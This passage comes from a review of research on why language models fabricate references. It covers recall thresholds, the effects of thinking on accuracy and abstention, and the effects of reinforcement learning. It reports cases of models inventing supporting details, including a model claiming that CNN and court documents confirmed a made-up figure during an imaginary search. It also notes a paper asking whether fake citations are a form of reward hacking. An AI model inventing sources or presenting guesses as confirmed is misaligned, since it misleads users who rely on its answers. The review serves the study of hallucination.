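V is the largest number of acceptable responses to any question, and opt is the lowest error rate any model of the same type could achieve at telling acceptable responses from false ones. The paper doesn't estimate opt for references, so the inequality shows how a poor model would cause errors, but not how many invented references result from this.

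The argument from repetition is also more convincing for titles than for the rest of a reference. A web page that discusses a paper usually gives its title and perhaps its first author, but is unlikely to list six coauthors or the page numbers. A paper can therefore appear often in the training text while some of its details appear rarely.

### Citation counts and accuracy

*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2026) looked for this pattern in GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model. Niimi asked the model, without search, for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checked the 100 references by hand. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 described a real paper but got some details wrong, and 17 were invented. Niimi used each paper's citation count on Google Scholar as a proxy for how often its details appear in the training data.

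For the real papers, the generated reference was closer to the true one when the paper had more citations. The correlation between a text-similarity score and the logarithm of the citation count was 0.75. Niimi estimated that GPT-4.1 began to shift from making up details to recalling them at around 90 citations, which most papers never reach, and that it reproduced references almost word for word from 1,248 citations.

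The upper threshold of 1,248 citations is only a rough guide, because it is just the lowest count in a cluster of nearly perfect references. Niimi's examples include bad errors above it. For instance, GPT-4.1 gave a paper with 2,613 citations an entirely wrong list of authors and the wrong journal. Nearly perfect recall seems to become possible at about 1,248 citations, but it isn't guaranteed. Both thresholds are approximate, since they come from one model, one field and 100 references.

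Among the 68 partly wrong references, titles and first authors were fairly steadily more accurate for papers with more citations. Coauthors and journal names were nearly always wrong for papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations, and volume and page numbers were unreliable even for highly cited papers. This agrees with the biomedical results on authors.

The two studies differ on years. Niimi found no relationship between a paper's citations and whether GPT-4.1 got the year right, and suggests that the model guesses a plausible date from the topic. Topaz and colleagues found that the year was right nearly every time. Selection explains some of the difference, since Niimi's field analysis covers only references that contained an error, while Topaz and colleagues' figure covers only those with a working identifier. The prompt may also have misled GPT-4.1, because it asked for recent papers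 and included a sample record dated 2023. The four faulty references that Niimi prints next to the correct records are all dated 2023, although the real papers came out between 2020 and 2022.

Even when a paper is mentioned often, a model can mix it up with similar papers. In one case, GPT-4.1 listed the right authors for a paper with 19,612 citations on generative adversarial networks, a method for producing images, but called it "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives". The paper's lead author had written two highly cited papers with almost the same title, and other researchers had written surveys of the subject. Niimi thinks the model blended them. In another case, GPT-4.1 made up a marketing paper from the surnames of real researchers, the opening words of a real title and the name of a real journal.

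### Stored but out of reach

A model can store a fact and still answer a question about it wrongly. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that when the largest models answer wrongly, they have usually stored the fact but failed to retrieve it. To distinguish missing facts from failed retrieval, the researchers built WikiProfile, a test based on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, and ran it on 13 models.

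They first checked whether a model had encoded each fact. They showed it the original passage up to the missing detail and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question about the detail. A fact counted as encoded if the model, without thinking, was right more than half the time on either task. Then they removed the passage and asked four questions about the fact. For the fact that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped form the Scottish band Love and Money, two questions asked for the bassist and two asked for the band. A fact counted as known only if the model was right more than half the time on all four.

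Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% without thinking. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall directly, and about 5% to 15% of those it had not encoded.

Storage was still a serious problem for small models. The smallest Gemma 3 model, with a billion parameters, failed to encode 85% of the facts, and the largest, with 27 billion, failed to encode 23%. In the leading models, the main problem with rare facts was recall. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most and least viewed fifths of their Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded but only 63.3% of the rare ones.

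The definitions account for part of the difference between encoding and recall. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds at either of two tasks, but it counts as known only if the model answers all four questions correctly. On direct questions alone, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, so someone who asks one question in the usual direction would see fewer failures than the headline figure implies. It still failed on about one in six facts that it could produce when it saw the original passage.

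### Does this apply to obscure papers?

The high encoding rates probably don't carry over to references. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that models were likely to have encoded, so that they could test small models too, and they warn that the results may not hold outside Wikipedia. Even their rare facts are about subjects that have their own Wikipedia article, and developers are likely to favor Wikipedia when they choose training text. The full author list of a little-cited paper has neither advantage.

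The gap between small and large models in the biomedical test also suggests that storage matters, although small models may be worse at retrieval too. The gap resembles the encoding results for the Gemma models.

The recall problem may also apply to references. A bibliography normally prints the authors before the title, so asking who wrote a paper reverses the order in which the model saw the two. In WikiProfile, GPT-5 recalled 74% of encoded facts on reversed questions, compared with 82.9% on direct ones. When Calderon and colleagues offered a choice of answers, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models. A model might therefore recognize an author list that it can't produce.

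The WikiProfile method works with other kinds of text, so researchers could use it to test this. They could cut off a real bibliography entry after the first author and see whether a model completes the list. If it can, but fails when asked for the authors, the problem is recall, and thinking might help. If it can't complete the list, there is little for thinking to recover. Calderon and colleagues note that a model can sometimes infer a fact it hasn't encoded, but they consider such answers less reliable and warn that depending on them may promote hallucination.

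### What memory cannot explain

Weak memory can explain a high rate of invented references in any model that works without search, whether or not it has had reasoning training. It also helps explain why small models do worse and why errors are concentrated in the coauthor names of little-cited papers. It could explain an increase caused by reinforcement learning only if the training erased stored facts or made them harder to retrieve.

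There is little sign that reinforcement learning makes models worse at recalling facts. DeepSeek-R1 got more SimpleQA questions right after its first stage of reinforcement learning, and o3 got more right than o1. The models that did worse at recalling references were Qwen models that had been trained to imitate R1 but had no reinforcement learning of their own. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking made answers more consistently correct in models trained to think, while step-by-step prompting made Gemma 3 models less consistent. They caution that these models also differ in size, data and other training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

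The singleton theorem doesn't predict an increase either. It sets a minimum error rate for calibrated models, and later training can make a model less calibrated. GPT-4's stated probabilities on multiple-choice questions, for example, matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterward. Since the formula subtracts the miscalibration term δ, a less calibrated model can have a lower error rate than the theorem would otherwise allow, for instance by declining questions about unfamiliar names. Its error rate can also be higher if it answers questions that the base model would have declined. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed list of answers would never hallucinate if it said "I don't know" to everything else. Similarly, a model that can't remember a paper's authors can leave them out, and how often it does so depends on its later training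 as well as its memory.

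## Does thinking help a model recall a source or invent one?

Thinking could raise or lower the number of invented references. It can help a model recall a fact it has stored but can't produce directly, as Calderon and colleagues found with WikiProfile. It can also add plausible but false details that lead to a false answer. Researchers can test which effect is larger by varying one finished model's thinking, but this doesn't measure any effect of the training itself.

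### Recall with thinking on and off

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested three models whose thinking they could switch off: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. They asked each model the 1,000 questions in SimpleQA Verified and another 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which fills simple question templates with different names. A quarter of the EntityQuestions sample asks who wrote a named work, the closest the study comes to asking for a reference. The rest ask for a product's maker, a musician's label or a person's spouse.

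The researchers drew 100 answers to each question with thinking on and another 100 with it off. From these they estimated pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. If c of the 100 answers are right, the estimate is:

pass@k = 1 − C(100 − c, k) / C(100, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. A model that is right twice in 100 tries has a 2% chance of being right with one answer and a 19% chance of giving at least one correct answer in ten. The measure is ordinary accuracy when k is 1, but a large k shows whether the model can produce the right answer at all.

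Thinking raised pass@k for all three models on both sets of questions, often by more at large k. In some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified, it nearly doubled pass@k. About 90% of the questions in that test need only one step, and the more complex ones did not clearly benefit more. The models therefore seem to have gained by recalling more rather than by breaking hard questions into parts.

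### Filler and facts

The researchers ran two further experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash to find out why thinking helps. In one, they replaced the model's thinking with the phrase "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original, and had the model answer again. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the gain did not come only from running the model in its thinking mode. A language model does some computation for every token, and this model could apparently use the extra computation even when the tokens were meaningless. On SimpleQA Verified, however, accuracy fell again when the filler was longer than 2,048 tokens.

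With its real thinking, the model was right 27.9% and 56.9% of the time on nearly the same questions. Filler therefore accounted for at least roughly three quarters of the improvement in single-answer accuracy. The content of the thinking mattered more when the researchers counted success over many samples.

The other experiment tested whether the content of a trace (the record of a model's thinking) helps the model answer. The researchers used a language model to list the facts in each trace and removed any that restated the question or gave away the answer. They then switched thinking off and supplied the remaining facts with the question. The model did better with these facts than with meaningless text of the same length. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash could not name the tenth king of Nepal without thinking. With thinking on, its trace listed all ten kings. When the researchers gave it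 the facts without the one about the tenth king, it answered correctly, but with meaningless text it named the seventh.

A model might recall a paper in the same way, by first listing the author's collaborators and other work. Gekhman and colleagues didn't test that, and they pooled their results for questions about authors with those for the other three kinds of question.

### When the recalled facts are false

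The facts in a trace come from the model's own memory, so they may be wrong. Gekhman and colleagues checked each fact with a search-enabled model. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of the traces whose facts were all correct ended in a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Much of this gap probably arises because hard questions lead to both false facts and wrong answers. To control for difficulty, the researchers compared traces for the same question, using only questions with at least ten traces containing false facts and ten without. For each question, they plotted the success rate of the traces with false facts against that of the clean ones, then fitted a line across questions. Equal success rates would give a slope of 1. The slope was 0.84 on SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions. Part of the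 difference from 1 may be statistical, because chance errors in rates based on as few as ten traces tend to flatten the line.

Another of their calculations suggests that the effect within a question is small. They simulated choosing only among traces that stated some facts, and then only among those whose facts were all correct. The stricter rule raised accuracy by little more than a point, from 30.2% to 31.3% on SimpleQA Verified and from 58.4% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions.

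The study also doesn't show that the false facts caused the wrong answers. Both may have come from some other problem the model had with the question, and the researchers did not insert false facts to test whether they changed the answers. They also told the checker to mark a fact as incorrect if it found no evidence for it, so some true but obscure facts may have counted as false. They found no mistakes when they checked 20 of its labels by hand.

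### Counting the wrong answers too

A rise in pass@k is weak evidence of how often a model invents references, because pass@k scores a false answer the same as "I don't know". A model that gives two right answers and 98 false ones gets the same score as one that gives two right answers and 98 replies of "I don't know". Thinking could therefore raise pass@k while increasing the number of false answers.

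In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) counted all three outcomes. The table shows their closed-book results for six models on 800 SimpleQA questions, with little or no thinking and then with a modest amount. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| Model | Thinking | Right | Wrong (share of all questions) | Abstained | Error rate among answers |
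|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Minimal | 20.1% | 24.5% | 55.4% | 55% |
| GPT-5 | Low | 41.4% | 14.9% | 43.7% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | Minimal | 15.0% | 82.4% | 2.6% | 85% |
| GPT-5 mini | Low | 22.1% | 40.6% | 37.3% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Off | 12.6% | 29.1% | 58.3% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | On | 22.4% | 48.1% | 29.5% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Off | 23.0% | 37.5% | 39.5% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | On | 25.9% | 46.3% | 27.8% | 64% |
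| Qwen3-8B | Off | 3.8% | 77.1% | 19.1% | 95% |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 3.3% | 30.0% | 66.7% | 90% |
| Qwen3-14B | Off | 4.0% | 48.6% | 47.4% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | On | 3.4% | 33.1% | 63.5% | 91% |

Thinking reduced wrong answers in four of the six models. GPT-5 answered more questions and got far fewer of them wrong. The two Qwen models recalled no more than they did without thinking, but declined to answer more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 gave more wrong answers, almost entirely because they answered more questions. The share of their answers that were wrong hardly changed.

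Most models had instructions to answer only when sure, but GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 did not, because with those instructions they declined more than 80% of the questions. With thinking on, Claude was also instructed to use its whole thinking budget, so its two rows differ in prompt as well as in thinking.

### Longer thinking

In their main experiment, Zhao and colleagues made 14 reasoning models think for longer. Accuracy barely changed for most of them, including o4-mini, which generated more than eight times as many thinking tokens. Wrong answers often increased. On SimpleQA, moving from low to high effort raised them by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b.

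For GPT-5, the increase roughly cancels the benefit of the first few hundred tokens. It was wrong on 24.5% of the questions with minimal thinking, 14.9% at low effort and about 24% at high effort. It still got about twice as many right at high effort as with minimal thinking. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a different task. Gemini 2.5 Flash read psychiatric cases that lacked the information for a diagnosis, and gave one anyway in 24.2% of cases without thinking, 18.9% with 128 tokens of thinking and 23.2% with 2,048.

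The extra errors came mostly from questions the models had declined to answer with less thinking. When gpt-oss-20b went from low to high effort, 95.0% of its new wrong answers on SimpleQA were to questions it had not attempted before. When models made fewer errors, they usually abstained more. xAI's Grok-3 mini gave fewer wrong answers with longer thinking, and 93.1% of the errors it avoided became abstentions rather than right answers.

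More computation doesn't have to make a model guess. Zhao and colleagues also had five models answer each question up to 15 times and took the most common response. This reduced wrong answers for all five, by 8 points for GPT-5 mini, mainly because the most common response was more often "I don't know". The increase in wrong answers with longer thinking may therefore come from extending a single chain, in which the model continues from each statement it has already written.

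Newer models may not follow the pattern, since Claude Fable 5.2 was wrong no more often on AA-Omniscience at its maximum setting than at "high".

### What thinking cannot add

Zhao and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for the flat accuracy. Without search, everything in a trace comes from the question and the trained model, so the trace can't contain more information about the right answer than the model already had. Call the right answer A, the trained model p, the trace T, the final answer R and the question c. Then:

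I(A; R | c) ≤ I(A; T | c) ≤ I(A; p | c)

Here I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. If there are m equally likely answers, a standard result called Fano's inequality turns this into a minimum for how often the model fails to give the right one:

Pr(R ≠ A) ≥ 1 − (I(A; p | c) + log 2) / log m

For a birthday that never appeared in training, I is zero and m is 365, so the model must fail at least 88% of the time however long it thinks. (A guess would actually fail 99.7% of the time, so the bound is loose.) Abstaining counts as failing, so the bound limits correct answers but doesn't determine whether the remaining responses will be false answers or refusals. Zhao and colleagues observed that the models attempted more questions, but they leave the cause open.

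This is compatible with the gains in *Thinking to Recall*, since a model may have information that it fails to produce when it answers without thinking first.

Thinking can help a lot when the model already has the relevant facts. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave models a biographical description that fitted two similar scientists, then a fact that ruled one out, and had them choose between the two names from memory. Going from low to high thinking reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors from 23.9% to 6.2%. GPT-5.2 improved only from 11.8% to 10.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got slightly worse, from 2.5% to 3.2%. Where Claude correctly answered separate questions about the facts needed to tell the scientists apart, more thinking cut its errors on the main task from 19.0% to 2.6%. A similar ability might help a model decide which of two real researchers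 wrote a paper. But the test can't show whether thinking leads a model to make up a name, because one of the two names was always right and "I don't know" was not an option.

A much simpler change, adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt, had a smaller effect. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), it raised gpt-oss-20b's recall by 1.1 and 1.3 points on two sets of closed-book questions. It did not help the study's reasoning models with mathematics. According to the paper, these models already reason well in mathematics because of their training, but don't do their best reasoning when they have to remember something.

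### Asking about things that don't exist

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tests invention more directly. Jung and Gonen made 62,411 names for things that don't exist by recombining parts of real names. "Nuclear chemistry", for example, became "entermolecule chemistry", and the invented conferences include "Methods in Intelligent Human". They discarded any name that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. A model had to say whether the thing existed, or answer a question that assumed it did, such as what it meant or when it began. Any reply that treated the thing as real counted as a hallucination.

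These are some of the results for invented terms:

| Model | Asked whether it exists | Asked what it means |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 40.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 2.4% | 41.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 30.5% | 54.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 4.1% | 54.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.4% | 67.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% |

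Jung and Gonen conclude that reasoning models hallucinate more than non-reasoning ones. The two models they classed as reasoning models, gpt-oss-20b and the DeepSeek model, explained invented terms more often than most of the others, though less often than Gemma 3. But the models differ in size, developer and training data, and the DeepSeek model was trained only to imitate R1. Some of the models they classed as non-reasoning can also think before they answer, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen 3 8B, which had one of the lowest rates in the study.

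The comparison within gpt-oss-20b suggests the opposite. It explained 54.8% of the invented terms at low effort and 41.0% at medium effort. These rates count only finished replies, and 19.5% of the medium-effort attempts ran out of tokens. Even if all of those had been hallucinations, the medium-effort rate would be about 52.5%, still slightly below the low-effort rate. On the other questions that assumed an invented thing existed, gpt-oss-20b left too many replies unfinished at medium effort for the comparison to mean much. At high effort, it finished too few replies for Jung and Gonen to report results.

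This seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' finding that the same model gave more wrong answers as its reasoning effort increased. But SimpleQA's questions are about real people and events, so the model can usually recall something true to build an answer on. When a term is invented, the model may have nothing to recall, and longer reasoning may give it more time to detect that. Neither group tested this explanation.

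For references, the wording of the question matters more than the ranking of models. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b treated only 4.1% of the invented terms as real when asked whether they existed, but more than half when the question assumed that they did. A user who asks for a paper showing some effect also assumes that one exists. Jung and Gonen also found that a model's abstention rate on invented names correlated much more closely with its rate on rare real names (0.78) than with its rate on common ones (0.31). A model that readily explains a nonexistent conference may therefore supply details about an obscure real one just as readily.

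Counting refusals as safe also misses some errors. Jung and Gonen checked 64 replies in which a model had abstained and found that 17.2% contained false information about something related. A chatbot could similarly say it doesn't know of a paper on one topic and then invent one on a related topic.

### Knowing when the evidence runs out

*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tests a related ability, recognising when there is not enough information to answer. In one part, a model answers questions about a long record of commands and output from a computer terminal. For about a fifth of the questions, the correct response is that the record doesn't contain enough information.

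Any amount of thinking raised GPT-5.5's overall accuracy, by about 8.5 points in one comparison. But on questions with no determinable answer, it did worse at three of its four thinking levels than with no thinking, and better only at the "high" setting. At medium effort it was wrong on 23.1% of these questions and on less than 3% of every other kind. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved on every kind of question as its thinking increased.

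In another part of the test, models predict the consequences of an action in simple simulated worlds. Thinking raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate from 19.7% to 24.0% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 20.1% to 25.2%. Liu and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning gives a model more chances to make up plausible intermediate states, but they didn't test this.

HalluWorld gives the model the facts it needs, so it doesn't test recall. It also had only about 105 unanswerable terminal questions, so one reply changes the rate by almost a percentage point. The results are still a reason to doubt that a model will get better at abstaining just because thinking makes it more accurate.

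### Experiments with references

Few researchers have varied how much a model thinks and measured the effect on its references. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* reports that the model's references were more verifiable at higher reasoning effort. In the HalluHard conversations, Fan and colleagues found that thinking reduced hallucinations, but more effort did not necessarily reduce them further. Their hallucination rate also counts real sources that don't support the claim, so it doesn't measure invented references alone. The GPT-5 comparison by Xu and colleagues can't separate the effect of thinking from that of web search.

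This limited evidence favours some thinking over none, and it agrees with GPT-5's SimpleQA results, which improved most with the first few hundred thinking tokens.

### How a guess becomes a "confirmed" answer

Individual reasoning traces show how false supporting details can accumulate. Zhao and colleagues print two from gpt-oss-20b, which was asked what year the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a Fellow of AAAI, an association for AI researchers, and told to answer only if it was sure. At low reasoning effort, it considered a few years and favoured 2012, but replied "I don't know".

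At high effort, the model wrote early in its trace that AAAI had named its first Fellows in 2001. This was false, and it ruled out the correct answer, 1993. The model then proposed 2005. It wrote that Mylopoulos's CV might list the fellowship under that year, then treated this guess as evidence. It also claimed to remember AAAI's own list for 2005, with Mylopoulos on it. After questioning and reaffirming the year several more times, it answered 2005. The trace also credits Mylopoulos with several books, including one called *Knowledge Engineering: A Conceptual Approach* (1990). Zhao and colleagues don't say whether the books exist.

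When asked for the amount of a bond in a 2006 Florida criminal case, Gemini 2.5 Flash used up its limit of 256 thinking tokens and answered that it didn't know. With 512 tokens, it described an imaginary search in its thinking and wrote, "It appears I'm getting confirmation". It claimed that CNN, The New York Times and summaries of court documents all gave a figure of $2 million. The bond was $3,000, and the model had no search tool. In effect, it had invented sources to support its answer. These examples come from a published summary of the model's thinking, which may differ from the full text.

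Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for support for what they already believe. They also measured where the final wrong answer first appeared in gpt-oss-20b's traces. On SimpleQA, it was 45.7% of the way through at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. The high-effort traces were more than eight times as long, so the answer probably came after more tokens than at low effort, even though it came earlier as a share of the trace. Much more text followed it, and the model often repeated the answer in that text.

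The two traces were chosen to illustrate a pattern, so they don't show how common it is, and neither involves a request for a reference. The closest published cases are still those in which o1 gave references even though its chain of thought showed signs that it was making them up. In those cases, the model had not reasoned its way to the false conclusion that the references were real.

### Does thinking make an invented reference more convincing?

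People who say that reasoning makes false references more credible may mean that the references themselves become more plausible. A model could use its thinking to match an author to a suitable field, journal and decade. Calderon and colleagues describe how a model can work out a correct answer it has not stored. It might recall that the band Oasis formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a well-known club there, and infer that the band played early concerts at the club. The same kind of inference could produce a reference to a paper that a researcher might well have written but didn't. This is conjecture, because none of these experiments compared the plausibility of invented references with thinking on and off.

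There may also be little room to make fabricated citations more convincing. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that a fabricated citation looks just as well supported as a real one to anyone who doesn't check it. Models without reasoning training already combined real authors with suitable titles and journals.

The claim could instead be about readers who see the thinking as well as the answer. Someone who read that three reputable sources agreed on the $2 million bond might reasonably trust the figure more. But the full trace can also give readers more reason to suspect an answer, by revealing doubt that the answer leaves out. For example, gpt-oss-20b wrote repeatedly in its trace that it was not certain about 2005, then gave the year without qualification.

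None of the studies described here measured whether seeing a model's thinking changes how readers judge its references. An experiment could show people the same real and invented references alone, with a summary of the thinking, or with the full trace, and record which references they believe and which they look up.

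## Does the reinforcement learning itself make models answer what they do not know?

Several groups have compared models before and after reinforcement learning. Their results suggest that the training can make models much more likely to answer questions that have no answer, though the size of the effect varies greatly. The evidence is mixed for factual questions that do have answers, and some of it favors reinforcement learning.

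### Mathematics problems with something missing

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. They tested the models on mathematics problems that lacked necessary information and on factual questions with no known answer, such as where all the aliens are. They instructed the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know.

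In one problem, someone erases a number from a set of consecutive whole numbers, and the solver must find the erased number from the average of the rest. The original version also gave the first number in the set. Without that detail, a model trained in the ordinary way assumed that the set had 18 numbers and answered 37. But a set of 35 numbers starting at 18 gives the same average if the erased number is 21.

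Refusals on unanswerable questions fell in all four models, in some cases by more than 80% relative to the starting rate. The models already answered most of these questions at the start of training, when their average refusal rates were between 0% and about 20%. The clearest example is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose refusal rate on one set of word problems fell from 30% to 8%.

Shi and colleagues then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The table shows refusal rates after each kind of training.

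| Model | Word problems, ordinary training | Word problems, with 10% unanswerable | Factual questions, ordinary training | Factual questions, with 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

With unanswerable problems in their training, the three larger models refused more often than they had before any reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 85% of the word problems, nearly three times its original rate. The smallest model barely changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training. Accuracy on solvable mathematics usually fell by five points or less, although it fell by ten points on one contest with only 40 problems.

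The rise on factual questions is striking because all the unanswerable training problems were mathematical. Shi and colleagues take it as a sign that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. But all five of their tests with answerable questions were also mathematical, so they don't show whether the models still answer factual questions when they can. A model that said "I don't know" to every factual question would score just as well on the unanswerable ones, such as those about aliens, but it would be useless for finding references because it would decline to name even papers it remembers.

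The way they counted refusals may also exaggerate the original fall. A reply counted as a refusal only if the model put the exact words "I don't know." in the box for its final answer, so a model that pointed out the missing information in some other way would have counted as answering.

### A much smaller fall in Tülu 3

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some lack a necessary detail, such as the dog's weight in a question about its dose of medicine. Others rest on a false assumption or are about the future. The researchers tested Tülu 3, an open family of models whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. In the table, abstention is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained, and accuracy is measured on questions that have answers.

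| Stage | 8B accuracy | 8B abstention | 70B accuracy | 70B abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 42% | 44% | 50% | 49% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 65% | 43% | 70% | 57% |
| After training on pairs of answers | 74% | 53% | 79% | 67% |
| After reinforcement learning | 75% | 51% | 79% | 66% |

The last training stage rewarded the models for correct mathematics and for following instructions that a program could check. It lowered abstention by two points in the smaller model and one in the larger. Kirichenko and colleagues call this a surprising degradation, but both models had gained ten points in the previous stage. The fall is also so small that a change in how the models worded their replies could explain it, because the language model that graded those replies agreed with human labels only 88% of the time.

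It is hard to say why the models trained by Shi and colleagues almost stopped refusing while Tülu 3 hardly changed, because the studies differed in several ways and neither tested those differences separately. AbstentionBench gives credit for any reply that expresses enough uncertainty or corrects a false assumption, so changes in wording affect its results less. Tülu 3's training was also broader. Its developers had used examples that teach a model when not to comply, taken from one of the collections in AbstentionBench, and their reinforcement learning covered more than mathematics.

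### Reasoning models that had no reinforcement learning

People usually quote a different result from AbstentionBench, that reasoning training reduces abstention by 24%. It comes from two models trained on written reasoning traces, with no reinforcement learning of their own. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1 abstained on 46% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 66% for the ordinary Llama 3.3. The other, s1.1, abstained on 43%, compared with 71% for the original Qwen model it was trained from. These drops of 20 and 28 percentage points average 24. In the same test, o1, which did go through large-scale reinforcement learning, abstained on 66% of the questions, only slightly less than the 69% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's non-reasoning model.

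The imitation results still help show how reasoning models fail. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the reasoning traces expressed uncertainty more often than the final answers did. The models often made up the missing detail and then answered as though the question had supplied it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models register internally whether a problem can be solved, yet don't abstain when it can't. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewards favoring definite answers cause this behavior. If so, a distilled model, which learns by imitating another model's traces, would have to learn the behavior from a teacher trained with such rewards.

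*The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) concludes that reinforcement learning for reasoning significantly increases hallucination, and much of its evidence also comes from distilled models. In four of the six pairs of models it compares, the reasoning model was distilled. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common human falsehoods, and HalluQA is a Chinese test that Li and Ng graded in much the same way. In HaluEval, the model has to choose the right answer to a question from two options. The table gives the share of truthful or correct replies for four comparisons, including one between OpenAI models that was not among the six pairs.

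| Comparison | Reasoning model distilled? | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | No | 53.0 → 45.2 | 70.6 → 51.8 | 59.1 → 51.1 |
| GPT-4o → o1 | No | 59.0 → 62.4 | 62.6 → 70.2 | 53.1 → 56.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Yes | 36.7 → 6.9 | 38.4 → 11.6 | 32.0 → 3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Yes | 26.4 → 8.8 | 36.7 → 14.6 | 12.2 → 4.6 |

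The HaluEval scores are suspicious because they are too low to be explained by ignorance alone. Guessing between the two answers would be right half the time, but the distilled Qwen model was right 11.6% of the time and its non-reasoning counterpart 38.4%. Many replies were probably unfinished or in the wrong format, and the distilled models may have had more trouble with the format than the originals.

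That leaves DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B as the reasoning models in the six pairs that went through reinforcement learning themselves. R1 did worse than V3 on all three tests, which is evidence for Li and Ng's conclusion. However, DeepSeek made both models from the same pretrained model with different post-training, so V3 is not an earlier stage of R1. OpenAI's o1 did better than GPT-4o on all three tests, which contradicts the general claim.

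Li and Ng also tried reinforcement learning with an extra reward for reasoning steps that agreed with supplied Wikipedia passages. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's HaluEval score from 48.0% to 83.0%, so reinforcement learning itself doesn't have to make a model less truthful.

### Do the theorems explain an increase?

Li and Ng offer three theorems about why a reward of 1 or 0 should lead to hallucination. Suppose that a model answers some question correctly with probability p. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a correct answer moves the model's parameters by an amount v, in the direction that makes the answer more likely, and a wrong answer doesn't move them. The mean and variance of the movement are:

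mean = p × v

variance = p(1 − p) × ‖v‖²

The first theorem holds that this variance is extremely high when p is small. But p(1 − p) is largest when p is 0.5, where it equals 0.25, and it falls to about 0.01 when p is 0.01. Unless v grows very quickly as p shrinks, the variance of a rarely correct model is small. What does become large is the spread relative to the mean:

standard deviation ÷ mean = √((1 − p)/p)

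This rises from 1 when p is 0.5 to about 10 when p is 0.01, and Li and Ng's proof mentions it. In practice, a model that is right once in 100 attempts learns only from that one attempt, so its progress will be slow and erratic. But erratic progress doesn't favor false answers over true ones or "I don't know".

According to the second theorem, a model has to keep trying varied answers to find the ones that earn a reward, and this randomness increases the risk of hallucination. The proof treats variety as a requirement for successful training but doesn't show that real training preserves it. The survey by Hu and colleagues describes research in which reinforcement learning made models' answers less varied, sometimes so much that the training stopped working.

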